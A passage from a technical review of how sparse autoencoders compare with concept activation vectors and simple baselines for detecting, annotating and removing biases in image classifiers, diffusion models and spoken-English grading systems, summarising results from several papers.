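| ResNet50, Waterbirds | 67.9 | 83.3 / 83.6 | 78.4 / 83.4 | 59.0 / 76.2 |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2 | 41.2 / 50.3 | 58.4 / 57.0 | 53.1 / 72.1 |

*Worst-group accuracy in percent with 25 / 200 labelled images per group, from Ahsan and colleagues.*

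With 25 images per group, muting outperforms DFR in three of the four cases, by a wide margin on ISIC with ResNet50. There, DFR has to fit many weights to 100 images and does worse than no correction. With 200 images per group, DFR matches muting in ResNet50 and outperforms it in AlexNet. The SAE thus mainly reduces the number of labels needed, presumably because choosing latents takes less data than fitting a new classifier.

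The ISIC result also shows little sign of collateral damage. After the correction, ResNet50's average accuracy over the four groups rose from 71.6% to 83.0%, and its average over the three groups other than the worst rose from 84.3% to 85.7%.

Muting worked almost as well when all the labelled images were benign and half of them showed a bandage. The disease can't affect which latents are chosen from such a set because none of the images show it, just as a box can't affect a timestamp CAV fitted on images without one. A CAV fitted to the same benign images would also have this advantage, but Ahsan and colleagues didn't compare muting with projection along one. Their results therefore show that an SAE can beat retraining when labels are scarce, but not that it beats a well-chosen direction.

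They also found that ResNet50's accuracy on Waterbirds hardly changed until they had muted more than 70% of the latents. They interpret this as a stable separation between the bias and the valid features. The result could also mean that most latents are rarely active or have little effect on the classifier. Muting those latents would barely change accuracy, even if the remaining ones mixed the bias with valid features.

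### Balancing an image generator

Bias in image generators usually means that some groups appear too often. In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to balance the output of two diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. Their method, DiffLens, trains a Top-K SAE on a middle layer of the generator. It then trains a small classifier to recognize an attribute such as gender from the layer's activations, and uses the classifier's gradients to find the most influential latents. Scaling those latents up or down changes the mix of generated faces.

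Imbalance here is the distance between the groups' shares of the generated images and equal shares. A portrait generator started with a gender imbalance of 0.226, or about 34% men, and DiffLens reduced this to 0.002, or almost exactly half men. The images otherwise changed little, with an average similarity to the originals of 0.948, where 1 means identical.

The clearest evidence for the SAE's value comes from an experiment without it, in which DiffLens adjusted the layer's original neurons instead. The imbalance was 0.072 and the similarity 0.860, and the images scored as less realistic on a standard measure. But Latent Editing, an older method that learns a single vector, reached an imbalance of 0.003 and a similarity of 0.947. For gender, using the SAE therefore worked much better than adjusting neurons but hardly better than using a single vector.

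Results for the other attributes were mixed. In the portrait generator, DiffLens reduced the imbalance in age from 0.592 to 0.401, while Latent Editing slightly increased it. Latent Editing reduced the imbalance in race from 0.718 to 0.317, while DiffLens reduced it to 0.447. In Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, DiffLens was the best method for gender and age. For race, it reduced the imbalance only from 0.558 to 0.401, while another method based on a direction reduced it to 0.175.

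The SAE split gender into visible traits that go with it in the training images, and some of those traits also belong to other concepts. One latent controlled short hair and another mustaches. A latent for turning the head to the side affected both gender and age, perhaps because that pose is common in pictures of older men. Balancing gender with these latents also changes how many people have short hair.

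### Insensitive tests and strong baselines

Researchers can test a bias-removal method only on a network that relies on the bias. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) planned to use Waterbirds, a dataset where the background usually matches the type of bird, to compute the spurious-correlation score for images. They dropped the score because DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer didn't seem to pick up the correlation.

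The score becomes useless when the biased classifier is nearly as accurate as the one trained on balanced data, because the formula divides by the difference between their accuracies. If they are 95% and 96% accurate, the denominator is one percentage point. A random change of half a point in the corrected classifier's accuracy then changes the score by 0.5, which is more than the gap between the best and worst SAEs that Zhu and colleagues tested.

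Other networks do rely on the background, as the low worst-group accuracies of the uncorrected AlexNet and CLIP showed, so results on Waterbirds are hard to compare between networks. Zaigrajew and colleagues also consider the dataset low in quality because its two bias concepts, land and water, are opposites. A test on such a pair can't show whether removing one concept damages an unrelated one.

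Simple baselines are hard for SAEs to beat, even on tasks that should suit them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers built on SAE latents with classifiers built on a language model's activations in four settings where the SAEs should have an advantage: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. SAEs won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. They also seemed promising for spotting spurious correlations, but Kantamneni and colleagues then obtained similar results without them.

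Zhu and colleagues compared SAEs with a difference in means for making language models safer. They measured safety with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and loss of ability with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the original model scored 19.0 for safety and 52.2 for knowledge. A Top-K SAE changed these scores to 69.8 and 49.1, the difference in means to 70.8 and 51.0, and AbsTopK to 70.2 and 51.3. The Top-K SAE did more damage for slightly less effect, while AbsTopK and the difference in means were nearly equal. Results were similar in the other three layers tested, one in Gemma and two in the larger Qwen3 4B. But refusing harmful requests has little to do with most questions on a knowledge test, so a difference in means can include little of the knowledge being tested. The comparison would be a harder test of the difference in means if the unwanted behaviour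 usually occurred together with the ability to be preserved, as rulers do with melanomas.

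## Do sparse autoencoders help find and label biased data?

SAEs supply candidate concepts before anyone has labelled the data, so they can help people find biases they didn't know to look for. Once someone has named a bias, a classifier trained on the ordinary activations usually labels the data for it better than SAE latents do. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether SAEs reduce the annotation errors that overlapping directions cause.

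### What an SAE offers an annotator

A CAV needs labelled examples of the bias, so a person has to find some biased images before using a CAV to annotate the rest. An SAE learns its latents without these labels, and a person then decides what each latent represents by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. Each image also has a separate value for every latent, so if each latent represents only one concept, an annotator can rank images by "ruler" without also ranking them by "ragged outline".

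In the running example, the timestamp CAV ranked 80 clean images with a box above 50 images with only a faint timestamp. A latent that reads only the timestamp would rank all 200 timestamped images first if not for the sparsity penalty, which lowers the value of every active latent by λ/2. With λ = 0.6, clear timestamps score 0.7, while faint ones, which have a strength of 0.3, score 0. The annotator can't tell the 100 images with faint timestamps from the 800 clean images, and so misses twice as many timestamped images as with the CAV.

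The annotator also has to recognise the right latents among thousands, and feature splitting may spread one bias over several of them.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. An SAE's reconstruction contains no more information than the original activation, so a classifier for a known concept loses no information by using the activation directly. To find an unknown concept, a person needs a list of candidates, which an SAE provides. They can then label the data for that concept directly and stop using the latent, so the latent's unreliability matters less. Latents could thus supply the first biased images for the CAV procedure, but the CAV fitted to those images could still overlap with other concepts.

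Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the training data of the language model Tulu-3 for pairs of latents that often occurred together although their descriptions had little in common. In 10,000 examples, latents for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts often occurred together with a latent for "hope" in the responses, because many answers to maths prompts contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tests with new prompts showed that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase in answers to maths prompts and also used it in some answers about coding. A language model that searched the same data for correlations did not find this pattern.

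The method still takes manual effort because there are so many pairs of latents. Two latents can also occur together because one partly responds to the other's concept. Jiang and colleagues therefore checked pairs from two other text collections by having a language model label each concept separately.

### How ConceptScope sorts concepts

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, turned this kind of search into an automatic procedure for image datasets:

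1. Train an SAE with 32,768 latents on CLIP's activations for small patches of the 1.28 million training photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes.
2. Discard latents that never respond strongly or that respond to too many images. This leaves 3,103, or about 9%.
3. Have the language model GPT-4o name each remaining latent from its five strongest images, which costs about $7 in total. The names help human readers but don't affect the sorting.
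4. For each class, take the 20 most active latents and test whether CLIP needs them to recognise the class. Those it needs are target concepts, and the others are context concepts.
5. Call a context concept a bias if its average activity in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for context concepts.

Step 4 hides the part of the image where the latent is active, then shows only that part. If s is CLIP's similarity between the whole image and the class name, the alignment score is the average over images of

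½ (s / s_hidden + s_only / s).

For an image of a freight car, the similarity s was 0.25. Hiding the region of the "freight train" latent lowered it to 0.20, and keeping only that region raised it to 0.27, which gives a score of 1.17. Hiding the railway tracks or the graffiti changed the similarity very little. Across datasets, the average score was 1.01 for target concepts and 0.87 for context concepts.

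This test works well for a ruler, which occupies its own region of the image, but poorly for extra brightness, because no region contains only the brightness. If a latent mixed rulers with ragged outlines, hiding its region would also hide part of the melanoma, so the procedure might classify the latent as a target concept and fail to report the ruler.

CLIP could have biases of its own that affect the sorting. To check, Choi and Lim pasted albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP gave the ocean images a higher similarity to "albatross", but the procedure still classified both backgrounds as context. Three versions of CLIP trained on different data also produced very similar sortings.

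### How well the latents match labels

Choi and Lim compared single latents with human labels in six datasets. For the baseline, two vision-language models, LLaVA-NeXT and BLIP-2, wrote captions, and a third model judged whether each caption implied the concept.

| Concepts | SAE latent | LLaVA-NeXT | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Textures | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Backgrounds | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
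| Facial attributes | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Emotions | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Actions | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

*F1 scores, from Choi and Lim.*

On average, about a quarter of the images that a latent marked didn't show the concept, and the latent missed about a quarter of the images that did. The comparison also favours the SAE, because Choi and Lim used labelled images to choose the latent for each concept, while the caption methods had no labels. A CAV fitted to the same labelled images would have been a fairer comparison, but Choi and Lim didn't include one.

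Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did make that comparison, using labelled attributes of birds and labelled objects in everyday scenes. For each concept, they picked the latent that best matched the labels, set aside the images it covered, and picked another for the rest, up to three in total. An image counted as showing the concept if any of these latents was active. In every type of SAE, these groups detected concepts better than single latents did, as one would expect if SAEs split concepts. But they did much worse than logistic regression on the original activations, which is a filter CAV.

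A latent can also match the labels by responding to something that accompanies the concept. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, or to remove one kind of object from a scene, and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off. In Top-K SAEs trained on the birds, adding latents mostly improved the match with the labels, but once the SAE passed a fairly small size, its latents responded much less reliably to the edits. An annotator who chose latents only by their match with the labels could choose the wrong ones. Latents for the unedited attributes, however, stayed stable.

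### Known and new biases in image datasets

To test whether ConceptScope finds known biases, Choi and Lim ranked test images by each bias latent and counted how many of the top ten showed the bias. ConceptScope scored 100% on Waterbirds and CelebA, as did two older methods. NICO++ is a harder dataset with six classes, each linked to a different background in 75%, 90% or 95% of its training images, depending on the version. ConceptScope scored between 73% and 74% on the three versions, while the best older method scored between 60% and 67%. The older methods train a classifier and look for patterns in its mistakes, whereas ConceptScope examines the dataset directly.

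The top ten images show little about how many biased images a latent misses. The NICO++ test set has 50 images for each combination of class and background, so a latent could miss 40 of them and still score 100%. This measure therefore wouldn't reveal absorption.

ConceptScope also found biases that nobody had labelled. In ImageNet, about 75% of the leatherback sea turtles are on beaches and 15% are underwater. Other examples include necklaces on mannequins and ice rinks in New York City. On average, a class had 2.45 bias concepts.

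A classifier doesn't necessarily rely on a bias in the data. Choi and Lim divided ImageNet's test images by how strongly they showed the target and bias concepts, then tested 34 trained classifiers on them. Accuracy was generally lower when the bias concept was weak, even if the target concept was strong. This is consistent with the classifiers relying on the bias, although images with unusual settings may also be harder for other reasons.

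For medical images, Choi and Lim recommend training a new SAE, perhaps on a more suitable encoder. Discovery is also possible without an SAE. *S²COPE* (2026) used a vision-language model to propose concepts for ISIC skin photographs, and the model produced phrases such as "green circular patch" without being given any artefact names. Filtering by these concepts found images with coloured patches at 95.5% precision and 83.4% recall, but it used patch labels to choose which groups of concepts to filter on.

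### CAVs fitted to SAE codes

One can also fit a CAV to an SAE's codes instead of the activations. In *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) tried this on two systems that grade spoken English. One uses the language model BERT to process a transcript, and the other uses the speech model Whisper, which also processes the audio. The grades should depend on a speaker's proficiency and not on their gender, age or first language.

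Their ordinary CAVs are filters fitted to 1,657 speakers. For the SAE version, they fitted the same kind of classifier to the codes of a Top-K SAE and multiplied its weights by the decoder matrix to get a direction in the original layer. They then computed the cosine between each direction and the gradient of the grade. A positive cosine means that moving along the direction raises the grade, and a cosine of 0 means that it has no effect.

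| Concept | BERT, 600 units | BERT, 20 units | Whisper, 2,048 units | Whisper, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level A2 or higher | 0.19 / 0.18 | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.11 / 0.06 |
| Level B2 or higher | 0.11 / 0.06 | 0.24 / 0.32 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.11 / 0.02 |
| First language Dutch | 0.09 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.11 / 0.03 |
| First language Gujarati | −0.03 / −0.02 | −0.10 / −0.15 | 0.00 / −0.01 | −0.04 / −0.01 |

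*Cosine with the gradient of the grade for the ordinary CAV / the SAE version, converted from the distances in Labroo and colleagues. A2 and B2 are levels of proficiency.*

The SAE version brought most of the cosines closer to zero. Labroo and colleagues conclude that it doesn't improve the measurement of bias.

The SAE version probably lost some valid signal, because most of the cosines for proficiency fell, and proficiency should affect the grade. For Dutch, a smaller cosine could also mean a cleaner direction. Dutch speakers scored 0.82 points higher than the others on a scale from 0 to 6, so the ordinary Dutch CAV may point partly towards proficiency, and removing that part would reduce its effect on the grade. Comparing Dutch speakers with others who have the same grades would help to distinguish lost signal from removed contamination.

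The classifiers separated the concepts better in the SAE codes than in the activations. This is weak evidence that the codes represent the concepts more cleanly, because Labroo and colleagues report the ordinary CAVs' accuracy on the same speakers used to fit them, and presumably did the same for the SAE version. For the two widest layers, the SAEs had 2,400 and 6,144 latents, more than the number of speakers, so a classifier could easily fit chance patterns. The SAEs also weren't very sparse, with up to 16 of the 80 latents active at once for the 20-unit layer.

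Mapping the classifier back to the original layer causes a further problem. If v_i is the classifier's weight for latent i and e_i is that latent's encoder row, the classifier reads an activation along

Σ_{i active} v_i e_i.

The encoder is non-linear, so different inputs activate different latents, and this direction depends on which latents are active. No single direction in the original layer gives the same scores as the classifier.

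The decoder is linear, so it does turn the classifier's weights v_i into a single direction, Σ_i v_i d_i, where d_i is the decoder direction of latent i. But this treats a filter as a pattern. In the toy layer, the decoder directions are (1, 0) for rulers and (0.6, 0.8) for ragged outlines. Suppose a ruler classifier gives the ruler latent a weight of 1 and the outline latent a weight of −1, to cancel noise that the two share. Decoding these weights gives (0.4, −0.8), which has a cosine of only 0.45 with the ruler direction. If a network relied only on ragged outlines, using this decoded direction would make it seem that rulers lowered the network's cancer score.

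Using the difference in means of the codes would avoid this error, but decoding that difference gives nearly the ordinary difference in means, as the earlier calculation for SwordBench showed. Labroo and colleagues suggest training the SAE to preserve the directions that affect the grade.

### Finding biases through a classifier's mistakes

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) use class labels, but no bias labels, to look for biases that a trained classifier relies on. They use non-negative matrix factorization instead of an SAE. For each class, they crop patches from the images that the network assigns to that class. They then approximate each patch's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions (ten for photographs), with no negative numbers in the directions or weights.

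Next, they take misclassified images and move each activation a step in the direction that reduces the error. This step tends to switch the "sea" concept on when the network has missed a waterbird on land, and off when it has mistaken a landbird at sea for a waterbird. Concepts that often change this way get a high bias score.

How often the bias had its own direction depended on the dataset. In Waterbirds, the method reliably found a concept whose strongest patches were mostly background, but this is an easy case because many patches contain only background. With coloured digits, the best-matching concept had an average cosine of at least 0.6 with the estimated colour direction at every setting tested. Networks trained on unbiased digits showed no strong colour direction, so the direction isn't an artifact of the method. However, the method never flagged a bias concept in ten runs for the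 digit nine, which was linked to grey. In CelebA, gender was spread over concepts for hair, lips and eyes, and no concept's correlation with the gender label exceeded 0.4.

Suppressing the flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. On the coloured digits, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the images used to find the bias. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the colour direction was entangled with the shape of the digits.

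The score also assumes that every member of a class shows the class's real features. Not every melanoma has a ragged outline, so a network may miss a melanoma because its outline is smooth. The correcting step could then switch on "ragged outline", which would give a valid sign of disease a high bias score.

Vitry and colleagues don't test an SAE, but their scoring method should work with SAE latents, since it needs only concepts that are on or off. With thousands of latents instead of ten directions, gender in CelebA might get its own latent, or it might split further.

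### What a direct test would measure

A direct test would vary how much a bias concept overlaps with a valid concept inside the network and, at each level of overlap, count annotation errors with CAVs and with SAE latents. Some existing experiments come close. ConceptScope did about equally well at all three correlation levels of NICO++, but its SAE and CLIP were trained on other images, so the correlation couldn't affect their directions. Mueller and colleagues varied the correlation only in the data for their SAEs and probes, and didn't search for biased samples. Klotz and colleagues compared latents with classifiers on the same labels, but didn't vary the overlap.

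Researchers could train several networks on skin images, varying how strongly rulers correlate with ragged outlines. Pairs of images that differ only in the ruler, or only in the outline, would show how far the two directions overlap in each network. The CAVs and the SAEs should then get the same images and the same number of labels, including any labels used to choose latents. Researchers would also need to vary the correlation in these images separately from the one in the network's training data, because either can change a CAV's direction.

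Researchers should again count the errors separately for each combination of ruler and outline, because the two methods may fail on different images. The CAV would mostly miss faint rulers beside smooth moles. If the SAE has a combined latent, its "ruler" latent could miss rulers beside ragged outlines. Researchers could then find more biased images by using both methods than by using either alone, even if both make the same number of errors.
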